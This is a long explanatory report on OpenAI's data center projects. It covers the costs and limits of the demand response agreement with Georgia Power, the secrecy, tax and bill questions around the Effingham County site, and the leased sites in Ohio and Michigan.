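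Batteries and generators let the chips keep running while the site draws less power from the grid. Batteries have to recharge afterward, which adds to overnight demand, and generators burn fuel close to the site's neighbors.

### What the cuts could cost OpenAI

To compare these methods, suppose Georgia Power asks for the full 1,000 MW for four hours on 20 days a year, which is 80,000 MWh in total.

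If OpenAI pauses computing, its main loss is the work the chips would have done. If computing on one chip is worth $2 an hour and the chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 2 kW, one MWh runs the chip for 500 hours and yields $1,000 of computing. The batteries in the table cost an assumed $200 per kWh of storage, and the generators burn 70 gallons of diesel per MWh at $4 a gallon.

| How OpenAI covers all 80,000 MWh | Cost per year |
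|---|---|
| Pausing computing | $80 million |
| Batteries that last 15 years | $53 million, before interest |
| Diesel generators it already owns | $22 million |

Pausing would cost less than this if OpenAI could catch up later, but a data center that is always full has no spare hours for that. The battery figure would also fall if the batteries earned money on the other 345 days. Still, if these numbers are roughly right, diesel is the cheapest choice for a company that has already bought backup generators.

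Diesel is also the worst choice for the neighbors. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) lists "Tier 2" diesel generators as the traditional backup at data centers. The federal limit for large engines of this type is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kWh. At that rate, covering the whole 80,000 MWh with diesel would emit about 510 metric tons a year. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, which is worst on hot, sunny days, when a southern utility is also most likely to ask for a cut. Newer "Tier 4" engines are limited to 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, which would lower the total to about 54 metric tons a year.

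Duke University's Nicholas Institute cites an Inside Climate News report of fears elsewhere that diesel generators would run more often if grid operators cut data centers off at peak times. The institute lists batteries, renewables, natural gas and cleaner diesel as alternatives. Federal rules limit how long an engine permitted only for emergencies can run outside them, so running one for 80 hours a year could require a different permit.

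Neither Geman nor Newsroom America reports which methods OpenAI would use in Georgia. Effingham County residents have good reason to ask, because a contract that limits only how much power the site draws from the grid would allow any of these methods.

### What a demand response contract has to settle

"Up to 1,000 MW" leaves most of the important terms open.

| Term | What the contract should settle |
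|---|---|
| Size | Whether OpenAI cuts by 1,000 MW or down to 2,200 MW |
| Notice | Whether it gets a day to prepare or ten minutes |
| Length | How long each cut lasts, and whether the utility can extend it |
| Number of calls | How many cuts the utility can request in a year, and on how many days in a row |
| Measurement | Which meter counts, and what level of use the cut starts from |
| Penalty | What OpenAI pays if it cuts too little or too late |

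The difference between cutting *by* an amount and cutting *to* a level can be large. Suppose the site is using only 2,500 MW one afternoon because crews are replacing servers. A contract that requires a 1,000 MW cut would bring it down to 1,500 MW, while one that sets a maximum of 2,200 MW would require a cut of only 300 MW. A maximum is usually more useful to a utility deciding how many plants to build, because the utility then knows how much power the site could need at the peak. It is also harder to manipulate. A customer paid for cutting by a certain amount could raise its power use just before a call and then take credit for coming back down.

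The methods OpenAI can use depend on how much warning it gets. A utility can forecast a heat wave days ahead, which leaves time to reschedule training. If a large power plant fails without warning, only power caps, batteries and perhaps generators are quick enough. If every paused job restarts at once afterward, the site could create a second peak in demand just as the first one ends.

For comparison, the two large California utilities that Norris and colleagues cite can interrupt customers in one program for at most 180 hours a year and at most 10 times a month. The assumed 80 hours in Georgia would be less than half that yearly maximum, but 20 calls in a single hot month would exceed the monthly limit.

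The penalty for ignoring a call has to be large enough that OpenAI wouldn't save money by paying it. In the example, one four-hour call costs OpenAI $4 million in lost computing, so with a $1 million penalty, OpenAI would save $3 million by ignoring the call. A utility could avoid this by setting a much higher penalty or keeping the right to reduce the site's supply itself.

### How such a small saving can spare a power plant

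At full load, a 3,200 MW site uses about 28 million MWh a year, so the 80,000 MWh in the example is about 0.3% of its annual use. Even that small share can affect what a utility builds, because utilities build for the hours of highest demand in the year.

Suppose a grid has enough plants to supply 20,000 MW. Demand reaches 20,000 MW on the hottest afternoon and exceeds 19,000 MW for only 80 hours a year. If a new data center adds a constant 1,000 MW, the existing plants can supply everyone except during those 80 hours. To cover them, the utility needs another 1,000 MW of plants that will sit idle 99% of the time. At an assumed $1,500 per kW, these plants would cost $1.5 billion. The utility can avoid building them if the data center switches off for those 80 hours.

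The same reasoning can apply to a power line, but only if the line is overloaded in the same hours. A line near the site might reach its limit on a mild day because another line is out for repairs. If the site is too large for the local lines, it will overload them all year, so cutting its power use on 20 summer afternoons would not avoid an upgrade.

The hours also have to come in short stretches. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas, and the grid operator had to keep cutting off customers for nearly three days. An agreement for four hours a day would have covered only a small part of that. To hold a 1,000 MW cut for 70 hours straight, OpenAI would have to give up 70,000 MWh, nearly the whole year's total in the example. Four-hour batteries would run out on the first day and might have no chance to recharge. Generators would need fuel deliveries on icy roads.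 OpenAI could keep training paused throughout, which makes pausing the most dependable method in a long cold spell, but the contract would have to allow a cut that long.

A utility that expects long shortages still needs power plants, or stored energy that lasts for days, even if its largest customers are flexible. Of the two emergencies OpenAI mentions, the "northern cold snap" may be harder to handle than the heat wave, because a heat wave tends to ease every night.

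### How much room the grid has

The most influential estimate of how much flexible load the existing US grid could take comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They collected hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. On average, demand in these regions was only 53% of its peak, which left much of the equipment idle most of the time.

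The study treated each region's highest recorded summer and winter demand as the most its grid could serve in that season. It then added a constant new load to every hour of every year. Whenever total demand exceeded the seasonal limit, the new load was cut by the difference. The study increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the load could have used in a year.

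| Share of its energy the new load gives up | New load the grid could take | Hours with some cut per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 0.25% case is similar to the demand response example, with its 80 hours and 0.3% of the energy, but the cuts are deeper. The new load must cut more than a quarter of its power in 35 of the 85 hours, and more than half in 12 of them. In the hour of a region's record demand, it must stop completely because existing customers are already using everything the grid can supply. OpenAI's maximum cut in Georgia is 31% of the site's power, so the Duke calculation assumes much more flexibility than OpenAI has promised.

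The study is easy to misuse in Georgia. Norris and colleagues estimate that Southern Company, which owns the main utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, could take about 8 GW at the 0.5% level. OpenAI's site alone would use 40% of that. Its contract was the seventh approved under Georgia's current rules for large users, according to Kann and Swartz, so other large users need capacity too. More than two-thirds of the site's power would stay on through every peak, so the site would need new supply, while the 8 GW estimate assumes that none is needed.

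The table also shows why flexibility gets harder as more data centers connect. Increasing new load by about two-thirds, from 76 GW to 126 GW, more than quadruples the number of hours with a cut. If a data center agrees to cuts on 20 afternoons a year, the grid might need them on 90 afternoons after its neighbors connect.

Norris and colleagues left out transmission lines and the time that power plants need to start up, and they write that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load a grid can add. They also did not count the extra plants that utilities keep beyond what their record peak requires, in case some fail. Counting this reserve would raise the estimate, but it is not clear that it should count, because using it for data centers would leave less protection against failures.

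According to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), a later Duke study by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing modeled which plants utilities would build over the next decade with and without flexible data centers. In most of their scenarios, flexibility saved the electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion and cut investment in the most common type of new gas plant by 10% to 50%. The low end of that range is for data centers that avoid only 1% of peak hours, which is probably closer to what OpenAI has offered. Moving work between regions saved more than delaying it.

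Estimated retail electricity prices were 0.5% to 2.8% lower, a saving of 75 cents to $4.20 on a $150 monthly bill. That is worthwhile, though a household would hardly notice the low end. The estimate assumes that data centers across the country take part. Ross and Ewing call their scenarios stylized and want later work to use more realistic data center loads.

### Trials on working AI clusters

Both Duke studies assume that data centers can cut their power when asked. Colangelo and colleagues tested this in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips in a commercial Oracle data center in Phoenix. Software from the startup Emerald AI controlled the computing jobs, and two local utilities helped set the targets. The cluster had to reduce its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours, and ramp back up over another 15 minutes. Afterward, it had to stay below its earlier power level.

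The software sorted jobs into four groups. One group could not slow down, and the other three could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. Before each event, a simulator used measurements of every job to predict which combination of caps, pauses and smaller chip allocations would reach the target with acceptable delays.

It worked on both real peak days the team chose. In a reenactment of California's August 2020 grid emergency, the cluster also cut power by the required 15% and then by another 10%. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all. Every experiment met its power target, and no job slowed down more than its group allowed.

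The result is good evidence that the basic method works, but it is less clear what it means for a site like Effingham County. The chips in Phoenix together draw about 100 kW at their normal limit, so a 25% cut saves about 25 kW. OpenAI's 1,000 MW would be about 40,000 times as much. The team also measured power at the chips, while a utility would bill and plan by the meter for the whole site, including cooling and network equipment. Most of the people who ran the trial work for Emerald AI, which hopes to sell the software, but the result is more credible because the utilities helped set the targets.

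The choice of jobs may matter even more. In one of the team's four job mixes, jobs that could not slow down took up 14 of the 32 servers. If all the servers drew the same power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by about 44% to reach a 25% cut overall. That cut would be much harder at a site that used most of its power to answer users.

How easily OpenAI could cut its power use depends on the same balance between training and answering users. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for 30% to 40% of the energy an AI model uses in a year, and answering users for about 60%. If the Effingham County site had that mix, training would use 960 to 1,280 MW. OpenAI would have to pause nearly all of it to cut 1,000 MW, unless it also moved user requests elsewhere or used batteries. The cut would be much easier if OpenAI reserved the site mainly for training. But OpenAI might want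 to use the site differently ten years later, and its promise to Georgia Power would be unchanged.

A newer trial addressed one of the gaps. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by a team from Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle, the utility National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute, describes tests on a 130 kW cluster that made both rapid and long power cuts while protecting priority jobs. The team also moved work between clusters in different places, toward grids under less strain. Colangelo and colleagues had suggested this method for jobs that cannot wait. But the cluster was tiny, and finding room elsewhere for 130 kW of work is much easier than for a gigawatt.

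Norris and colleagues report that Google has also reduced non-urgent computing at full-size data centers during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. Bitcoin miners have gone further. One company in Texas has cut its power use by as much as 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining. Miners lose little money by stopping because an hour of mining is worth little more than the electricity it uses. An hour of AI computing is worth many times more than its electricity, so payments large enough for a miner would probably be too small for OpenAI.

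### The end of "five nines"

Data center operators used to resist any such arrangement. Their standard was "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large data center company was still defending the standard in a meeting about a year earlier. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he said.

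That is one executive's impression, and it is probably too sweeping. A hospital or a bank that rents servers may still want 99.999% uptime, and its contract may include penalties for missing it. Norris and colleagues list such contracts among the main reasons data centers rarely joined demand response programs in the past, along with low payments and the difficulty of getting several tenants in one building to agree. OpenAI would be the main or only user of a site it develops for itself, so it would have less trouble getting tenants to agree.

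Giving up five nines would also be less drastic than it sounds. The 80 hours in the example are more than 900 times the downtime the standard allows, but they would affect less than a third of the site's power. ChatGPT can keep answering as usual while OpenAI pauses training, and a three-month training run can lose a few afternoons without anyone outside the company noticing. Data centers used for training kept the five nines standard of ordinary data centers more from habit than need.

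### Would OpenAI keep its promise, and would households benefit?

The cuts may be expensive for OpenAI, which counts on more computing to raise its revenue and will not want to leave chips idle.

The best reply is that a flexible site can get a faster grid connection, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* also points out. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), of the consulting firm ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that where power is short, developers increasingly have to bring either their own supply or flexibility. At the assumed value of $1,000 per MWh, running 1,000 MW of computing for one extra year is worth almost $8.8 billion before costs. That is more than the cuts would cost over a century, at $80 million a year.

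This makes the promise more believable, since OpenAI doesn't have to be generous to keep it. But the promise might weaken once the site is running, because OpenAI already has the benefit and each later call to cut power is only a burden. Norris and colleagues describe arrangements in which a customer accepts cuts only until the utility finishes its grid upgrades. That can be fair if the customer pays for the upgrades. But residents who hear that a data center will protect the grid may expect it to do so for as long as it operates, so the contract should give an end date or state that there is none.

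In principle, the cuts should be simple to check. A large customer's meter records its use at short intervals, so Georgia Power will know within the hour whether OpenAI has responded, though the public may not. In a press release by Winckler, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and the Sierra Club criticized the approval of the Georgia contract as secretive. Maggie Shober, the alliance's research director, said it was still unclear how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers. Her complaint was about costs in general, but it also applies to flexibility, because outsiders can't judge what a cut is worth without knowing what it saves.

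A short public report after each call would solve much of this. It could state how much power Georgia Power asked OpenAI to cut, how much OpenAI cut, and how many hours the generators ran. A week later, none of that information would be useful to a competitor.

Standard rules would help too. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June 2026 that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines. Without them, each utility must negotiate its own terms with a customer that may know far more about AI computing than it does. Small rural utilities would be at a particular disadvantage.

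The largest doubt is whether Georgia Power will build less because it can count on OpenAI to cut its power use. Households save money only if it does. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a financial reason to build the plants anyway. It also has a legitimate reason, since it would be blamed for a blackout if OpenAI failed to respond. Georgia's commissioners could find out by asking how many megawatts of planned construction Georgia Power has dropped because of the agreement. If the answer is none, the cuts might still help in an emergency, but customers would be paying for plants that the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

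## OpenAI's own site in Effingham County, Georgia

Project Camellia is OpenAI's site in Effingham County, just outside Savannah. OpenAI plans four buildings on 1,400 acres of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, an industrial park near the town of Rincon. Georgia Power would deliver 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032. The buildings would cover about 101 acres, or 7% of the site, according to The Current (2026), a news site for coastal Georgia. Buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces together would cover about 65%, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*.

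County leaders value the project at $20 billion. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI vice president, expects it to cost more than $30 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). The $20 billion figure matches what OpenAI has committed to spend. The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's affiliate Octans GA LLC signed a memorandum with the county's development authority that calls for $4 billion of investment and 80 jobs in each of five phases from 2028 to 2034. Katti's figure is a forecast, and a company has good reason to commit to less than it expects to spend.

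### How the deal came together

Georgia Power brokered the first meeting between OpenAI and the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, an unelected board that owned the land and can grant tax breaks, on October 30, 2025. The authority signed an NDA. Its chief executive, Brandt Herndon, says about 75% of the companies it works with require one, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input*. On April 21, almost six months into the talks, Herndon told a town hall that the authority was not actively considering a data center.

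Some county commissioners and the school superintendent also knew about the talks but had not signed an NDA. "We didn't want to scare them away," Commissioner Roger Burdette told angry residents at the July open house, according to The Current's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's November promise to limit NDAs would have made little difference to these officials. A county that wants residents to hear about a project early also needs a rule on when its own officials must disclose it.

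The project needed no rezoning vote because the county already allowed data centers on industrial land. Commissioners had added them to a list of permitted uses in January 2025 and extended the list to heavy industrial zones that April. County Manager Tim Callanan says nobody asked the county to add data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026) supports him as far as OpenAI is concerned, since it also puts the change well before the company's first contact.

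The development authority's board unanimously approved the deal on July 21, two days ahead of its usual schedule, on a date OpenAI chose. The authority had emailed notice of the meeting to seven people three business days ahead, with an agenda that referred only to "Project Gateway". Three people from OpenAI attended, and nobody from the general public did. OpenAI announced the project the next day.

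### From the announcement to December

After the July 23 open house, the project went through a state review called a Development of Regional Impact. In these reviews, a regional planning body studies a large project's effects and makes recommendations, but the local government decides. The final report came out on August 26, the day Georgia's Public Service Commission approved the power contract. The report raised concerns about wetlands, floodplains, stormwater and wildlife, and recommended that the county look into drainage and flood risk.

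Callanan expected commissioners to review the site plan on September 14. They didn't take it up until early November, when Burdette asked for clearer assurances about noise and safety and the board postponed its vote to November 17, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). OpenAI published its national promise of independent noise studies during the delay. On November 17, commissioners unanimously approved the plan as residents in the room held protest signs, the Effingham Herald reported.

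By early December OpenAI had land, a power contract and an approved site plan. Before it could build, it still needed other approvals, including land-disturbance permits and a detailed development plan with wetlands and stormwater reviews. The moratorium that commissioners postponed to January would probably affect the next data center more than this one, because the county has already approved so much of OpenAI's project.

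### Will OpenAI own and operate it?

OpenAI's national promise to pay all its power costs covers future sites it "owns and operates", as EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's affiliate now owns the land. But the development authority, a public board, must take back legal title, though not control of the site, before OpenAI can receive its tax break, according to The Current's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026). In arrangements like this, which are common in Georgia, the company uses the site and makes agreed payments instead of property tax, because the authority's property is exempt.

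It would be unreasonable for OpenAI to treat this as a way out of its compact, and there is no sign that it intends to. The buildings and the operator are less certain, because OpenAI had not chosen a finance and development partner when it announced the project.

As of December 2026, OpenAI is the developer and, through its affiliate, the landowner, but it has not publicly settled who will own or run the finished data center. OpenAI probably intends the national compact to apply to the site. The Georgia Community Compact it promised in July could remove the doubt.

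OpenAI has already made the county a broader promise on electricity than its national one. It said in July that residents' rates "will not go up" because of the project, a promise that covers residents' bills as well as OpenAI's own. The national compact would mainly add the noise studies, the yearly hiring figures and the financial assurances, but Georgia Power's contract, which is already signed, determines how much financial protection customers have.

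### What the county gets

| Benefit | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 400, rising to about 1,000 by 2032 | The memorandum requires 80 in each of five phases |
| Land sale | $773.6 million, shared with a private developer | OpenAI has paid |
| Payments in place of property tax | About $870 million over 15 years | The rate is fixed, but the property's value is an estimate |
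| Community benefits | $80 million over the life of the project | A public promise, not in the memorandum |
| School meals | $4.8 million for 14,000 pupils | A grant from OpenAI |
| Codex credits | Up to $71 million | For college and technical students across Georgia |

OpenAI forecasts 1,000 jobs at the site, but the memorandum requires at most 400. w.media reports that there will be 400 jobs when the site opens in 2028, while the memorandum requires only 80 in the first phase and doesn't require 400 until the fifth, which could be as late as 2034.

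The land sale has brought in the most money so far. The authority bought nearly 2,600 acres for about $31 million in 2006, or roughly $12,000 an acre. OpenAI paid about $537,000 an acre, based on the price in the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Paid $773.6 Million for Effingham County Land, Records Show* (2026). About $350 million of the sale price was in the authority's account by late August, so the developer presumably received most of the rest. In 2016 the authority gave the developer broad control over the industrial park, partly to recoup the debt it took on to buy the land.

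This money would help fund tax relief for homeowners. Local agencies proposed cutting property tax rates by six mills, which would save the owner of a $300,000 home $720 a year for at least three years. One mill is $1 for every $1,000 of assessed value, which in Georgia is 40% of market value. On August 31, the authority agreed to transfer up to $90 million to the county and schools over three years, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). It also gave up its own two-mill tax for 2026 and will vote each year on whether to do so again.

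In July the county had estimated a 40% cut in the average homeowner's property tax, according to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026). After the land money runs out, OpenAI's yearly payments would have to fund a cut that large.

Those payments should average $58 million a year. Georgia Power, the county's largest taxpayer in 2025, paid $7 million. OpenAI will pay half of a fixed 32-mill rate, so $58 million implies an average market value of about $9 billion, less than half of the project's $20 billion cost. That valuation may well be right, since OpenAI will build in phases and chips lose value quickly. But the revenue depends heavily on appraisals, and OpenAI can hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval.

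Because OpenAI pays half the normal rate, its tax break is also worth about $870 million. Herndon defends it as a way to protect the schools. Georgia gives extra money to school systems with little taxable property per pupil, and the arrangement keeps the data center out of that calculation. This is a good reason for the authority to hold the title and collect agreed payments, but it doesn't explain why the discount had to be 50%, because the authority could in principle have charged more under the same arrangement.

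The other benefits are much smaller. OpenAI raised its community money from $20 million to $80 million shortly before the deal, according to an unnamed source cited by The Current. Over the 25-year power contract, $80 million is $3.2 million a year, or about $43 a year for each of the county's 75,000 residents. The school meals grant is about $343 per pupil. If it covers one school year of 180 days, that is $1.90 a day, and parents will want to know who will pay for meals the following year.

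The $71 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, would cover 710,000 students at $100 each. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value, and most would go to students outside Effingham County. OpenAI plans yearly independent audits in Georgia to check whether it keeps these commitments.

Some critics want more of the land sale money to go to the county's hospital and other infrastructure. Their case grew stronger on November 3, when voters approved property tax relief but rejected a sales tax, leaving $200 million in local projects unfunded, according to Effingham Herald headlines.

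### Will electricity bills go up or down?

In January 2025, Georgia adopted special rules for new electricity customers of 100 MW or more. The rules let Georgia Power put stricter terms in these customers' contracts than its standard rates contain. OpenAI says the rules prevent Georgia Power from passing the cost of serving the site on to existing customers. In a letter to the commission's staff, the environmental group NRDC and several other organizations critical of the project praised the rules but asked the staff to object to OpenAI's contract unless it fully protected existing customers (NRDC, 2026).

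Georgia Power says large users will lower other customers' bills. In a statement in tED magazine, it projects savings of about $950 million a year from 2029 to 2031, including at least $15 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. In December 2025, the company had promised $8.50 a month.

The projected savings come from all the large projects announced so far and growth that Georgia Power still expects, not from OpenAI alone. Households would get only part of the money. If all 2.7 million of the utility's customers saved $180 a year, the total would be $486 million, so about half of the $950 million must go to businesses and other heavier users.

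The "savings" may not bring household bills below their current level. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* describes the $950 million as extra revenue from large users, which lowers other customers' bills only if it exceeds the cost of serving those users. Georgia Power also agreed in July 2025 to freeze its base rates for three years, according to Fortune (2025), so rates could rise again around the time the savings begin. A household's bill might then rise by $15 less than it otherwise would have.

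The largest assumption is that the data centers will be built. In December 2025 the commission approved about 10,000 MW of new capacity, 80% of it for data centers. OpenAI's site would use 3,200 MW, about 40% of the capacity approved for data centers.

To see how much depends on this, suppose the plants and lines for new large users cost $1.5 billion a year, and those users are due to pay $2.45 billion. (Both figures are invented, but the difference is Georgia Power's $950 million.)

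| Payments that arrive | Left after costs | Typical household bill |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $950 million a year | $15 a month lower |
| 80% | $460 million | About $7 lower |
| 60% | A $30 million shortfall | About 50 cents higher |

With these numbers, losing a customer that accounts for 40% of the payments would wipe out the saving. The real effect should be smaller, because OpenAI would owe something under its contract, and Georgia Power could sell the power to someone else or cancel plants it hadn't started.

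Commissioner Peter Hubbard, a Democrat who won his seat after campaigning against Georgia Power's rate increases, reviewed the contract for these risks. He told the Effingham Herald that he considers whether a customer's collateral would cover the utility's costs if the project ended early, whether the utility could reassign the plants, and whether the minimum monthly payments are high enough. He called the protections "almost like a promissory note", which a future commission would have to be willing to enforce.

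Hubbard got a longer review but still thought the contract had received too little scrutiny. It is unclear how far the commission could have gone beyond the protections its staff added. The Current reports that the commission could review the contract but not veto it, though consumer and environmental groups wanted the commission to reject the deal.

Residents can't judge the protections because Georgia Power redacted the contract "in its entirety," as Patrick King II complained in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*. Georgia Power spokesman Joshua Peacock replied that publishing customers' terms would hurt the utility's ability to compete and eventually hurt ratepayers. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the price, but a much weaker one for hiding the collateral and minimum payment, which are part of a public rule for data centers in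 Ohio.

If OpenAI left and its payments and collateral fell short, the commission would have to divide the remaining cost between Georgia Power's shareholders and its customers. Georgians have some reason to worry, because residential customers paid for cost overruns at the utility's nuclear plant. OpenAI's promise not to raise rates is plausible as long as the company takes the power and pays for it, but the public cannot check what would happen if it stopped.

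### Water, the school and the power plant

The industrial park is in what Georgia calls a water "Red Zone", where the state has reduced withdrawals from the Floridan aquifer to keep salt water out. OpenAI says that with closed-loop cooling, the site will use about as much water as an office building with the same number of workers. If 1,000 workers each used 15 gallons a day, the site would use 15,000 gallons a day.

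Rainwater may be the larger issue. If hard surfaces cover 65% of 1,400 acres, an inch of rain would drop about 25 million gallons on them. Savannah Riverkeeper warns that the runoff could carry pollutants into nearby waterways. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* reports that one resident at a public session on August 29 also objected to large-scale battery storage above an area where water seeps into the aquifer.

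Callanan answers that the likely alternative was about 8 million square feet of warehouses, roughly twice the floor space of the data center. OpenAI adds that warehouses would bring more traffic. Both points are fair, and warehouses would also create rainwater runoff. But they wouldn't need 3.2 GW of power or large banks of cooling equipment less than a mile from Blandford Elementary School, which had 941 pupils in 2025.

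The power supply could bring more pollution to the same county. Georgia Power wants to expand Plant McIntosh, a power station in Rincon, and the state held a hearing in August on two more combined-cycle units, according to the Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* (2026). These units burn natural gas and use the exhaust heat to make more electricity. Georgia Power says it needs the expansion to meet energy demand, so OpenAI is not the only reason for it. OpenAI's promise to pay its costs does not address the exhaust that people near Rincon would breathe to supply power to customers across Georgia.

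### Warnock's moratorium and the civil rights complaint

Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, visited the site and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction. Under his proposal, the state could exempt a project only if it did not raise anyone's water or electricity bills, received no "sweetheart" tax break, involved no nondisclosure agreements, caused no air or water pollution, and left no doubt about its noise and light, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*.

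Project Camellia would already fail because of its NDA, and a 50% tax discount would be hard to defend under the second condition. The ban on pollution is so strict that any site with diesel generators might fail it. Warnock also has no vote in Georgia's legislature, where more than a dozen data center bills stalled in the spring of 2026. Garden City and Camden County, both on the Georgia coast, have set closer precedents by passing moratoriums of their own.

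Five days after the announcement, an Effingham resident asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate the county. The *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2026) argues that the county put the data center beside a working-class neighborhood and a school where 51% of pupils come from low-income households. The resident also asked the EPA to seek a halt to the project until a full federal environmental study is complete, and to make the county consider more isolated industrial land, such as land near Plant McIntosh.

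The complaint raises a reasonable question about the choice of site, but it is a weak civil rights case. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin, while its evidence is about income. The complaint also accuses the county of spending five years preparing roads and sewers for a secret technology campus, although OpenAI first met the development authority nine months before the announcement. The county may have been preparing for industry in general, which would not have been secret in an industrial park.

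### The lawsuits

Three lawsuits were a more immediate threat to the project by November. In the first, the plaintiffs argue that the county should have held a public hearing before it allowed data centers on industrial land without conditions, according to The Current (2026). If a judge agreed and struck down that part of the zoning, OpenAI might need the public approval it has so far avoided.

In the second lawsuit, the plaintiffs accuse the development authority of unfair secrecy and ask a judge to void key parts of the deal (Lee, 2026, *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*). In October they asked the judge to cancel the land sale without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). The July meeting will probably matter to the case, because Georgia requires seven days' notice of regular public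 meetings and The Current found no notice of this one on the authority's website. Herndon says all the board's meetings are open and comply with state law.

In November, three residents filed the last of the suits, accusing OpenAI and local officials of fraud and civil racketeering, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026). The residents are asking for money, so even a win might not stop construction.

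The case over the land sale could cost the county the most. Before the suit was filed, the authority had promised part of the proceeds to the county and schools, and the school board had cut its tax rate, relying on that promise. If a judge cancels the sale, the authority may have to repay OpenAI money it has already handed out.

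## Leased sites in Pike County, Ohio, and Saline Township, Michigan

Residents of Pike County, Ohio, and Saline Township, Michigan, have to deal mostly with companies other than OpenAI, while residents in Georgia can take their complaints to OpenAI as the developer. SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, will own and run the Ohio data center and lease it to OpenAI. In Michigan, Related Digital is building a data center for Oracle, which will run it for OpenAI. OpenAI's national compact covers only future sites that the company "owns and operates", so people in both places depend on other promises, few of which they could enforce against OpenAI.

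### The site in Pike County

SB Energy plans 17 buildings on and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon. The plant enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001, and the federal government is still cleaning up radioactive and other contamination there. The complex would reach 10 GW, and OpenAI has leased space for about 8 GW of computing equipment. Baxtel's data center directory entry *SB Energy* reports that an OpenAI affiliate signed a separate 20-year lease for each building.

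It is unclear how much of the complex will stand on federal land. In March, the Trump administration announced the complex for the old plant site. In June, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported that SB Energy had applied for a state permit to build on private land as well. By November, SB Energy had cut the application from a little over 1,000 acres to less than 500, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). A federal document attributed a delay in one permit to SB Energy's change "to avoid a cultural site". SB Energy said it had several reasons for dropping the land and still plans 10 GW, some of it outside this application.

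Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March. In mid-November, SB Energy told Forster that grading was beginning on a limited area where it already had permits. The company expected to start building the first 800 MW phase before the end of the year and to bring it into service in stages from 2028.

### The gas plants and power lines

The first 800 MW would run mostly on the existing grid. The rest needs new power plants and lines. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on gas-fired plants, and another $4.2 billion would go to grid upgrades by the utility AEP Ohio, according to Ohio University (2026).

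Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant* describes a plant that would start at 2,000 MW by the end of 2028 and grow to 10,000 MW, more capacity than any gas plant now running in the United States has. It would cover 770 acres and needs approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Most of the money comes from a trade deal in which Japan agreed to finance American projects in return for lower tariffs.

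SB Energy's commitment to pay for the grid upgrades and lines doesn't cover changes in wholesale power prices. If the data center opens before the gas plant, it will add up to 800 MW of demand to a regional grid where supply is already tight, and wholesale prices could rise for everyone in the region. If the plant opens on time, its 2,000 MW would be more than the first phase needs, and prices could fall. SB Energy says it has ordered its turbines, which are scarce, and will have them in time.

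Ohio's rule on minimum payments may protect ratepayers more reliably than any of the companies' promises. If AEP Ohio serves the first phase under that rule, the customer must pay for at least 680 of the 800 MW it reserves, even if OpenAI leaves the servers off.

### What supports the job figures

OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 permanent ones. In November, Pike County (2026) published a term sheet summarizing the deal it is negotiating with SB Energy. The term sheet includes the same number of permanent jobs, but only as the company's own estimate. It lists an average salary of about $110,000, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said $80,000, a difference of about $75 million a year in wages for 2,500 people.

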